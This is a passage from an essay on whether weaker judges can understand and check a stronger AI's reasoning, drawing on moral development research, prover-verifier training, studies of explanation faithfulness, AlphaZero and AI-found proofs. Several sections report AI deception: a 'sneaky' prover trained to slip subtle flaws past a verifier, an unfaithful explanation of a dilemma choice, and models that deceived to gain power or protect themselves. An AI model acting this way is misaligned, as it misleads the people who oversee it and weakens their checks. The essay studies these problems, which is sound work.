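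A later study at Utrecht avoided the need to paraphrase. Boom and colleagues gave 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students three sets of nine statements about what to do in a dilemma. The statements in each set represented Stages 1 to 5 and the four steps between them, and all nine favored the same action. Participants sorted each set from simplistic to wise. The statements within a set were roughly equal in length, and those for higher stages did not have significantly more complex sentences, so participants could not simply rank them by length or sentence complexity.

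On average, the university students put the main stages in Kohlberg's order up to Stage 4, and the high-school students up to Stage 3. Above those points the order was close to random. The researchers also grouped participants by their scores on a separate test of moral reasoning and correlated each person's order with Kohlberg's (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The average correlation was 0.33 for people between Stages 2 and 3, 0.48 for people at Stage 3, and 0.62 for people between Stages 3 and 4. Boom and colleagues conclude that people recognise the order of the stages at least up to their own stage.

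That holds much better for groups than for individuals. A person who sorted the five lowest statements perfectly and shuffled the top four at random would score 0.92 on average. The two groups of university students averaged 0.53 and 0.59, so they must have made many mistakes among the lower statements too. Sorting is also an imperfect test of understanding, since someone might follow two arguments and think them equally wise. Still, the study suggests that people have trouble telling which of two arguments well above their level is better, even when they can dismiss a poor argument from below it.

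### Doubts about the stages

All these studies rely on Kohlberg's scale, which has many critics. Rest and colleagues, who defend a modified version, list six objections: that it is sexist, confuses morality with social convention, is culturally biased, presents a political ideology as intellectual progress, is philosophically naive, and has little to do with morality as people experience it. According to Crain, Kohlberg's original sample was 72 boys.

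Very few people reach the top of the scale. Kohlberg had expected some of his subjects to reach Stage 6 as adults, but none had by 1976. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that perhaps the sixth-stage people of the 1960s had regressed, "or maybe it was all my imagination in the first place". Even Stage 4 is rare among the young. Colby and colleagues found that only four of 235 high-school students used any Stage 4 reasoning. Rest and colleagues attribute the shortage of high scores partly to Kohlberg's interviews, which require people to produce their arguments unaided.

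The order of the stages has also been doubted. According to MoralEdK12's *Social Domain Theory*, Kohlberg's group followed people over time in the early 1970s and found anomalies in the sequence. Some researchers adjusted the descriptions of the stages. Turiel instead developed a different theory, in which children's ideas of morality and of social convention develop separately. After Kohlberg's group had revised the scoring, Colby and colleagues (1983) reported that people moved up one stage at a time and did not fall back. But Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, repeated a questionnaire study that had supported the order and found no clear sign of it among 234 people.

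The psychologist Robert Siegler, whom Rest and colleagues follow on this point, argues that children usually have several ways of thinking about a problem at the same time. As they develop, they rely more on the better ways and less on the worse ones. He pictures development as overlapping waves rather than a staircase. If he is right, people don't have a single stage, so a rule about reasoning "one stage above one's own" is too imprecise to be true or false.

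Philosophers object that Kohlberg built one contested moral theory into the scale. Campbell and Christopher's *Moral Development Theory* (1996) traces his view of morality as adherence to formal rules to Kant, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* notes that his preference for one philosophy over its rivals annoyed philosophers. This matters for the comprehension claim because a person who rejects a Stage 6 argument may have understood it and disagreed. Asking listeners to restate the argument is a partial safeguard against mistaking disagreement for misunderstanding, but a hostile listener may restate it unfairly. The two are much easier to tell apart in mathematics and biology, so evidence from those subjects is a better guide to what explanations can do.

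### Teaching above the level

The best-known opposing view comes from the American psychologist Jerome Bruner, who proposed in *The Process of Education* (1960) that teachers can teach any subject, in some "intellectually honest form", to any child at any stage of development. He accepted that children think differently at different ages. He wanted teachers to translate an idea into the child's way of seeing things and return to it later in more formal versions, an arrangement he called a spiral curriculum.

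Bruner offered this as a bold hypothesis, and one of his own examples shows its limits. Ten-year-olds could play games whose rules came from advanced mathematics, and even work out the rules themselves. But they floundered when someone tried to make them learn a formal description of what they were doing. They had learned something real about the subject, but whether it was enough depends on what they needed it for. A child who can play the game can apply its rules to a new position, but probably can't check a theorem about them.

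Siegler's *Three Aspects of Cognitive Development* (1976) shows in more detail what can keep a child from understanding an idea. Children saw a balance scale with weights on evenly spaced pegs along each arm and predicted which side would go down when the experimenter released the arms. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance. If there are three weights on the second peg on the left and two on the fourth peg on the right, the right side goes down, because 2 × 4 is more than 3 × 2. Young children usually count only the weights and choose the left.

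Siegler showed the results of problems like the one above, in which weight and distance conflict, to five-year-olds and eight-year-olds who all used this weight-only rule. The eight-year-olds tended to learn from these results, but the five-year-olds did not. This is a problem for any simple form of level-matching, because both groups started with the same rule.

The difference lay in what the children noticed. Siegler showed them an arrangement of weights, hid it, and asked them to rebuild it from memory. The five-year-olds usually remembered how many weights there were, but not which pegs they were on. So when they watched the right side go down, they had not registered the positions that explained it. Siegler then taught five-year-olds to count the pegs as well as the weights. After that, they too began to learn from the conflict problems, and the gap between the age groups shrank. They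 had needed a short lesson in what to look at, and a teacher who knew only their level of reasoning would not have thought to give it.

Kelemen and colleagues taught children a harder subject, natural selection, in *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection Using a Picture-Storybook Intervention* (2014). Schools usually leave it until adolescence, and many adults misunderstand it. Young children tend to think that animals have features because they need them. The researchers read children aged five to eight a picture book about invented animals called pilosas, which use their trunks to catch insects. Some have wide trunks and some thin. When the climate changes, most of the insects move into narrow tunnels underground. Pilosas with thin trunks can still reach the insects, so they stay healthier and have more young, which usually have thin trunks too. After many generations, nearly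 all pilosas have thin trunks.

After the story, many of the children could explain how the population had changed and apply the explanation to a different kind of animal, and they still could three months later. This nearly meets Hills's test for understanding, and it is better evidence than the transfer results from debates. The study compared children before and after the story without a control group, but five-year-olds are unlikely to work out natural selection by answering questions about it.

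A defender of level-matching could reply that no step of the story was above the children's level. The children already knew that animals need food, that hungry animals are less healthy, and that babies resemble their parents. The book left out genes and arranged familiar facts so that each led to the next. This reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up most of the original claim, because it implies that natural selection as a subject has no fixed level and that its difficulty for a child depends on which steps the explanation uses.

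Of the three claims, only the comprehension claim holds up, and only once the stages are dropped from it. The growth claim fails because people also advance after hearing reasoning two stages above their own, or after discussions in which nobody tries to present reasoning from the next stage. The preference claim fails because people are drawn to arguments they can't follow. But the evidence from Rest's adolescents, Siegler's five-year-olds and the pilosa story fits the view that people can follow an explanation only if they already have the ideas its steps use, or acquire them along the way.

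This limit is real, but it depends on how many ideas the learner is missing and how long each takes to learn, not on a count of stages. Siegler's children lacked one thing, which a short lesson could supply. Someone who has never studied number theory is missing many ideas, some of which make sense only after learning others.

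## Making a stronger system's reasoning readable to a weaker one

The pilosa story worked because its writers chose steps that young children could already follow. AI researchers have tried to train models to write for weaker readers in a similar way, and they call this goal legibility. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) describes legible reasoning as clear and easy to check. In practice, it treats a system's solutions as legible to a reader who accepts the correct ones and rejects similar-looking wrong ones. Legibility therefore depends on the reader, and a proof can be legible to Terence Tao but not to Liam Price.

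Legible reasoning can be wrong. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, gives a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. One solution multiplies 3 by 5 to get Shawna's age, multiplies by 5 again, and concludes that the father is 75. Anyone who compares it with the question can see the mistake. (He is 45.)

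Reasoning can persuade a judge even when it is illegible. In another problem, Alex makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them. The small model acting as judge gave a high score to a solution that discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade", possible pressure from Alex's relatives, and fate, but never works out that 48 glasses are left. The studies of elaborately worded moral arguments found that such wording can impress people in a similar way.

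A legible explanation can still be unfaithful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, so the principle had not decided its answer.

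### Training against a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging those from less heavily trained models.

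The researchers then tried a prover–verifier game, adapting an idea that Anil and colleagues had published in 2021. The prover is the stronger model, which writes solutions. The verifier acts as the judge, and in the main experiment it had about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute. The prover's instructions tell it which of two roles to play. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a misleading prover (the paper calls it "sneaky") earns reward for wrong solutions that convince it. Each round has two phases:

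1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They use problems with known answers and a mixture of solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover in both roles against this verifier, then add its solutions to the mixture for the next round.

Both models start from scratch each round, so only the training mixture changes. Tricks that fooled one verifier become training material for the next, and the misleading prover takes longer each round to find a new trick. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with one subtle flaw.

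The game depends on how the prover is rewarded. Kirchner and colleagues compared the verifier's score for each solution with the average score for that problem. A solution at or below the average received a fixed penalty. A solution above the average received a reward equal to its margin over the average if it suited the prover's role, helpful or misleading, and a penalty of the same size if it didn't. When they tried a reward that prioritized the role over the verifier's score, the verifier did not reliably become harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and misleading provers had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

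To test whether people benefited too, the researchers gave 75 contractors at most 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected 15,983 judgements. Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were about as easy for people to judge as the original model's, although the trained prover solved many more problems. This is encouraging because only a small language model evaluated the solutions during training. But most adults can do grade-school mathematics, so the contractors probably lacked time rather than the concepts needed to judge the solutions.

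The misleading solutions may also have become harder for people to judge, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

The verifier also has to be the right size. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were barely readable. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, while a misleading prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. If they are right about small verifiers, this kind of training can't help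 a judge who is too much weaker than the prover.

### The cost in accuracy

Training for legibility improved accuracy less than training on correct answers alone. OpenAI says the game achieved about half the improvement. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracy as 60% with the game and 80% with training on correct answers alone. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

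Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee tried this with a solver trained only for correctness and a translator trained against a small verifier. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9%. In their version of the older game, with a single prover, accuracy was 22.3%. That comparison probably exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making solutions readable, since Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

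Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, which theirs did 99.8% of the time. This is a much weaker requirement than reporting how the solver reached the answer. The translator can use a different argument, and when the solver is wrong, a translator that keeps the answer has to argue for a wrong answer.

### What weaker models can use

Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train them mainly to get the answer right, so this text, called a reasoning trace, may be little use to a weaker reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models. The questions came from competition mathematics (MATH), the logic puzzles in a law school admissions test (LSAT), and graduate-level science (GPQA). The researchers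 gave much smaller models openings of different lengths from each trace, called prefixes, and asked them to finish the problem from there.

Their main measure, transfer utility, is the smaller models' accuracy averaged over all the prefix lengths. Suppose a smaller model is right 20% of the time after reading a quarter of a trace, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% after all of it, for an average of 50%. If the important step in another trace comes only at the end, the figures might be 10%, 10%, 10% and 80%, for an average of 27.5%. A smaller model could also score well by copying an answer that appears early in the trace. But when Roytburg and colleagues used only prefixes that ended before the answer appeared, the models' ranking stayed much the same.

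More accurate models tended to write traces with lower transfer utility. The correlation was weak (−0.39), and controlling for trace length barely changed it. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models at 81% but ranked eleventh in transfer utility, while OpenReasoning-32B ranked second with an accuracy of only 58%. Kimi-K2-Thinking tied for third in accuracy and ranked first in transfer utility, so a capable model can evidently write traces that help weaker ones.

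A strong model can skip steps that a weak reader needs. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that weaker models gained less from a frontier model's compressed reasoning than stronger models did, though they still gained a lot. Ordinary training is unlikely to correct this, because the scores from the reward models that Roytburg and colleagues tested were almost unrelated to how useful the traces were to other models.

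The researchers also asked small models to judge whether whole traces were correct. Some wrong traces contained the models' own mistakes. In others, a larger model had inserted an error partway through and carried it on to the conclusion. The table gives the correlation between transfer utility and precision. Precision here is the share of traces marked as wrong by the small model Phi-3-Mini that were in fact wrong.

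| Questions | Errors | Correlation with precision | After allowing for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Inserted | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | Models' own | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Logic puzzles | Inserted | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Science | Inserted | 0.77 | −0.09 |

In mathematics, traces with higher transfer utility helped the judge catch more of the errors. On the logic puzzles, they reduced false alarms but didn't help the judge catch significantly more errors. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length.

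Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to what the judge needs to know. A small model can check a line of arithmetic or a logical inference by working through it. A science trace may depend on a fact about a chemical reaction, and a model that doesn't know the fact can't work it out from the trace. In the debates about hidden stories, a program confirmed that each quotation was genuine, but here the judge has no such check on the fact. Spelling out more steps therefore helps a judge that can check each step but does little for one that lacks the facts the steps rely on.

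These correlations come from about a dozen models, and they don't show that rewriting a trace to raise its transfer utility would make it easier to check. The study also included no human readers.

### Whether explanations are faithful

Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help people predict what a model will do in similar cases. In one of their tests, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, guesses what the first will say about a patient who differs in one or two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If its accuracy is *A* without the explanation and *B* with it, the score is

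(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*).

A rise from 70% to 79% gives 0.09/0.30, or 30%, meaning that the explanation removed 30% of the predictor's errors.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations from 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. They helped most with predictions about diabetes (43% on average) and least with moral dilemmas (6%). Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them.

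These scores may overstate how much the explanations revealed about the models that wrote them. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the scores were still 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations consistently scored about two to four points higher, which suggests some self-knowledge. But most of the benefit came from having a plausible case for the answer, whichever model wrote it.

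Making an explanation more convincing can make it less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested how well models could edit a text to change their own decision about it. Larger models did better. One style of prompt led to smaller edits that better matched the evidence people considered important but were less likely to change the model's decision. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models' reports about themselves, such as "I'm uncertain", changed with the wording of the situation even when the state they described stayed the same.

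Reading the full trace doesn't solve the problem either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step in a trace influenced the answer, then tested whether the text alone revealed which steps mattered. The text revealed this fairly well when the answer was wrong but hardly at all when it was right, so a trace is less useful to a judge who wants to know how a system reached a correct answer.

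All these measurements are open to dispute. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models, partly because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this variation for two models. For one, Qwen3-32B, it would have limited even a perfect predictor to a score of 78%, but the actual score was 36%, so the variation explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

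### Experts who must explain themselves

Human experts have long had to justify their decisions to people who know less than they do. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that this affects what they do as well as what they say:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts cannot grasp many of the experts' actual reasons.
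3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give justifications that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts what experts do and say.

Nguyen gives two reasons for the second step. The first is that reasoning can take training to assess even when it is fully written out, as when a statistician checks whether someone has manipulated an analysis. The second is that some expertise is hard to put into words. A skilled pediatrician can tell at a glance from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact that it needs attention, but may not be able to turn that impression into an argument.

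The philosopher Onora O'Neill had pointed out the mildest distortion, in which experts act as before but invent reasons for the public. A doctor might follow a trained instinct, then record a reason that fits the official criteria. Nguyen thinks closer oversight does more damage, because it limits experts to actions they can defend in public. Members of Congress once criticised the National Endowment for the Arts for funding plays that sold few tickets. An agency in that position might consider only plays likely to sell reasonably well, while still choosing the best of them on artistic grounds.

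In the most serious cases, experts adopt the public justification as their own goal, as when the agency starts choosing plays for their ticket sales. Nguyen borrows an example from Theodore Porter. For over a century, the US Army Corps of Engineers weighed many considerations when it chose projects. Under pressure from Congress, which suspected favoritism, it began to publish cost-benefit analyses, and its engineers came to use these as their main guide.

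Transparency exposes corruption and bias, and outsiders often can't tell a corrupt decision from a subtle one, so Nguyen doesn't conclude that the public should leave experts alone. He thinks that transparency also makes experts lose some of their skill, and that people must decide in each case how much of that loss to accept.

The legibility tax looks like a small example of this loss. Kirchner and colleagues' prover had to write solutions that a much weaker model would accept, and it solved fewer problems than an unconstrained prover. A translator avoids the loss by leaving the solver's reasoning unconstrained, but this brings back O'Neill's worry that the public justification is not the real one. Kirchner and colleagues still think a translator may be the better choice. They warn that training the reasoning itself to be legible may limit performance and make models more likely to hide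 their intentions.

### Is a sound substitute enough?

A translator may well give the judge a simpler argument than the one the solver used. This needn't matter if the judge only wants to know why the answer is right, because the reasons for a conclusion are distinct from whatever caused the system to reach it. Lichtman and Tao's shortened proof differs from the text that GPT-5.4 Pro wrote, but someone who follows it understands why Erdős's conjecture is true. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers focus on making traces valid, meaning that each step is sound, and treats whether a trace reflects what the model relied on as a separate question.

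This reply weakens premise 3 of the verification argument. A judge who can't verify the system's own steps may be able to verify the steps of a different argument for the same conclusion, much as children could follow the pilosa story without knowing about genes.

The substitute does have to be sound, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee that. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a model trained only on valid solutions to artificial school mathematics problems. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the model's correct answers came with invalid reasoning. The figure rose to 7.5% with 20 operations and 31.6% with 23. A judge who knows that an answer is right still has to check the argument before accepting it as the reason.

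Outside mathematics, a substitute explanation can be true and reasonable but leave out too much. Suppose a medical system recommends keeping a baby in hospital because of a subtle pattern in its movements, but the written explanation cites a slightly raised temperature. The temperature is a reason for caution, but a doctor given only that reason might sensibly send the baby home. An explanation can also make a case look stronger than it is, as the report on electric buses did by leaving out the cost of chargers. A valid proof remains valid whatever its author left out, but an omitted fact can undermine the case for a practical decision. For such decisions, faithfulness matters again because the judge needs to know what else the system took into account.

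It also matters to a judge who wants to rely on the system in future. Some people would defend the principle of not taking active measures, so GPT-5.2's explanation might satisfy a judge who asked only whether there was a case for driving straight on. But that judge would then wrongly expect the model to drive straight on after the swap. Merry and colleagues define an explanation as for a particular audience and purpose, and one that justifies an answer can be useless for predicting the next answer.

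Sometimes no readable argument can adequately replace a system's own reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues point out that people easily recognise faces but find it hard to say why a face belongs to a particular person. If a system had to give a readable argument for every face it identified, it would have to identify fewer faces or make up its reasons.

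## Teaching the judge what it could not follow

Rewriting an argument for a weaker reader does not change the reader's abilities. The stronger system could instead teach the reader the missing ideas. Premise 4 of the verification argument, that the judge's capacity is fixed, would then be false. People often learn from experts, so over a long enough period the premise is plainly false for most subjects. It is less obvious that people can learn something from an AI system that no person knew before, because no human teacher could help with the lesson or check it.

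### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

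To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and one it had rated lower. They then looked for a vector *v*, a direction in the network's internal activity, that satisfied

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every move *t*.

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activity after move *t* of the continuation AlphaZero preferred, and *z*ₜ⁻ is its activity at the same point in the other one. So whatever *v* represents is at least as strong at every point in the preferred continuation as at the same point in the other. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many vectors can satisfy these inequalities, so the researchers picked the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, which leaves most entries at zero. They call such a vector a concept, and they used other positions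 where the same inequalities held as puzzles to teach it.

Many of these vectors stand for familiar ideas or fit only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They used a student, an early version of AlphaZero saved during training, that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained the student on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues tie that figure to how they selected the student, so it doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge students failed to learn. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because human games could account for them as well as AlphaZero's games could. At these rates, 17 or 18 of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

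Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
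| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than reported. Whole-number changes with that pattern of rises and falls can't have an ordinary standard error below about 0.3. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

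The players may also have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. They compared the student networks with a group trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no comparison group for the grandmasters.

### What the grandmasters learned

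In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board to provoke a pawn push from Black, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had picked. The pawn push exposes Black's king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be losing if Black hadn't pushed the pawn. A grandmaster can see all of this by playing through the continuation, and so understand the reason for a detour that looks like a waste of time.

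The concept that connects this puzzle to others is much harder to define. Schut and colleagues admit that what the concept's examples have in common may not be clear, and warn that their own descriptions may not capture it. Still, the player who studied the concept went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two of four new ones. On Hills's account of understanding, this player had gained some ability to handle similar cases without being able to explain the idea, much like Nguyen's pediatrician.

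These players were about as close to AlphaZero as a human judge can get, yet after the lesson they still missed more than half of the puzzles, and they were taught only concepts that had passed the filters. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could recognise human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. If AlphaZero is similar, a filter for teachable concepts may leave out the hardest ones, and with them much of what makes it strong.

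Chess also has a clear measure of success. A player who doubts a lesson can try it in real games and see whether it wins, while a judge of economic policy has no comparable test. The study, however, counted an answer as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would have played, so the scores show only that the players came to agree with their teacher more often.

### A teacher that keeps track of the pupil

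AlphaZero can't hold a conversation, so the grandmasters had to learn from its moves alone. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose using language models as more active teachers. (Kim also worked on the chess study.) Over a long conversation, the model would infer what its user knows and misunderstands, then teach things slightly beyond what the user could manage alone, in Vygotsky's zone of proximal development.

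They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and design puzzles for that weakness. Siegler similarly found out what his five-year-olds had missed and taught them that. The player could also ask the model questions. The developers could add new words to the model's vocabulary for ideas that have no human name, so that the model and the player could discuss them directly.

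Kim and colleagues give hypothetical examples but no experiment, and they expect the method to be hard to test. The user's replies determine what the model says next, so no two people would get the same lesson, and researchers would struggle to tell what had helped. Kim and colleagues recommend also measuring practical results, such as whether developers find faults in a model faster after talking to it.

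They also concede that the method relies on a cooperative model. A conversation with a deceptive model may miss important behavior, and they think methods that examine the model's internals directly may be better when the stakes are high. They wrote in June 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they saw this as a good time for people to catch up.

This is a serious concession for a judge, who can't assume that a system cooperates while checking whether it can be trusted. An honest teacher can use an accurate picture of what the judge doesn't know to decide what to explain next, but a dishonest one could use it to choose mistakes the judge would miss.

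### How experts took over an AI's proof

The best recent example of people learning an AI system's reasons comes from computer science. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes roughly *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent.

The Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes, written two years earlier, on why researchers believed the hypothesis. Many people had tried and failed to find a faster method. The writer called this "not mathematical evidence" but shared the general opinion. So even the experts had only assurance that the hypothesis was true, and it turned out to be false.

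*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent by itself saves less than 2% of the steps. But researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too, so refuting it undermines those arguments. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand it, simplified and strengthened it, and wrote it up for others.

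Researchers already knew how to turn 3SUM into the problem of multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers, where only some entries of the result are needed. Calculating those entries one at a time is too slow, and the fast methods calculate the whole table. Claude's algorithm starts from a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips every operation that contributes only to unwanted entries. This is worthwhile because Coppersmith's method relies on an algebraic identity due to Arnold Schönhage. It wouldn't work well with most other fast methods.

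Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. They had nearly all the necessary concepts before they saw Claude's proof, but they lacked one good choice within a strategy they knew. Premise 4 was hardly an obstacle for readers like them.

They then did things that someone relying on the proof's authority couldn't have done, which is much stronger evidence of understanding than a few solved chess puzzles. They removed the need for random choices in Claude's original algorithm and extended the method to requests for entries that nobody has specified in advance. They could also identify problems that the method doesn't speed up, such as deciding whether three out of *n* points lie on a line.

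In November, another group followed up with a different fast algorithm for 3SUM, described in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026). They used a similar approach to disprove the corresponding hypothesis about sums of *k* numbers for every odd *k*.

Claude had also verified the main results in Lean, so nobody had to understand the proof to be sure of them. In another case, from late October, people could be sure of a result well before they understood it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a similar belief about how long it takes to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The paper came with a Lean formalisation and a label that listed human understanding as "some parts". A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported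 that a simpler refutation had appeared.

Learning from a machine's proof takes time even for specialists. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes working through the proof an AI had found for their open problem. The researcher fell behind on other work and wasn't sure whether reading the proof had given them any deeper intuition. If AI systems produce proofs faster than specialists can absorb them, most proofs won't be studied this closely, even where someone could in principle learn the reasons.

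### Teaching moral reasons

There is no proof checker like Lean for moral questions, and people disagree about what would count as a better answer. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) let participants decide which values were wiser. They showed a representative sample of 500 Americans three divisive requests that someone might make to a chatbot, including one for advice about abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to when it replied.

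The answers became short descriptions of values. One was for the chatbot to encourage the person to make their own choice without imposing any other agenda. Another was for it to help the person find people in their life with more wisdom and experience. Participants then saw pairs of values and said which was wiser for that situation. The researchers combined these comparisons into a "moral graph", with links from each value to the ones people thought wiser.

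Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had decided beforehand who counted as an expert. Participants also said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

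People will accept a process that ranks someone else's values above their own, and these descriptions come closer to reasons than a vote for or against abortion does. But people can think a ranking is fair without understanding why the winning value is wiser. Rest's adolescents preferred moral arguments that most of them couldn't restate, and participants here could likewise prefer values they don't understand. Researchers could test this by asking participants to apply the value they had ranked wiser to a situation they hadn't discussed.

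*Vertical Moral Growth* (2025) takes the opposite approach and fixes the ranking in advance. It proposes that developers stop treating everyone's moral feedback as equally good and instead train models on reasoning from Kohlberg's Stage 6, the stage of universal principles. Endo's *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* describes fuller tests. GPT-4o wrote 50 dilemmas with Stage 6 answers, which experts approved. Endo then trained several models to prefer these answers to their original ones.

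Afterward, reviewers who knew Kohlberg's scoring method rated every model's reasoning on new dilemmas between 5.6 and 6.0. A separate test used 40 prompts that allowed the model to deceive to gain power or protect itself.

| Model | Deceptive responses before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Japanese | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, in English | 45.0% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.5% | 37.5% (rise not significant) |
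| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.0% | 50.0% |

Two Llama 3 models were still deceptive in 75% and 87.5% of cases after training. The Qwen models sometimes justified their schemes by appealing to universal justice. Endo thinks the results differed mainly because GPT-4o received deeper training, but no experiment has separated the effect of deeper training from the effect of differences between the models.

The obvious objection is that the method assumes the ranking in dispute. Someone who thinks that loyalty to family can outweigh an impartial principle may have considered the principle carefully and rejected it. Kohlberg's scale counts that person's feedback as less developed, which decides the disagreement in advance. Endo replies that ideas such as justice and dignity recur across many traditions, and acknowledges Carol Gilligan's criticism that the scale undervalues an ethics of care. But agreement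 that justice matters doesn't settle how much it matters when it conflicts with care. Endo also notes a "self-referential" problem, since GPT-4o learned from answers that GPT-4o had written.

### When the pupil marks the teacher

A similar worry applies to all teaching by AI systems. A system that teaches its judge shapes the standard the judge will use to evaluate it. The judge may then approve more of the system's answers because it has learned to recognise good ones, or because it has adopted the system's views.

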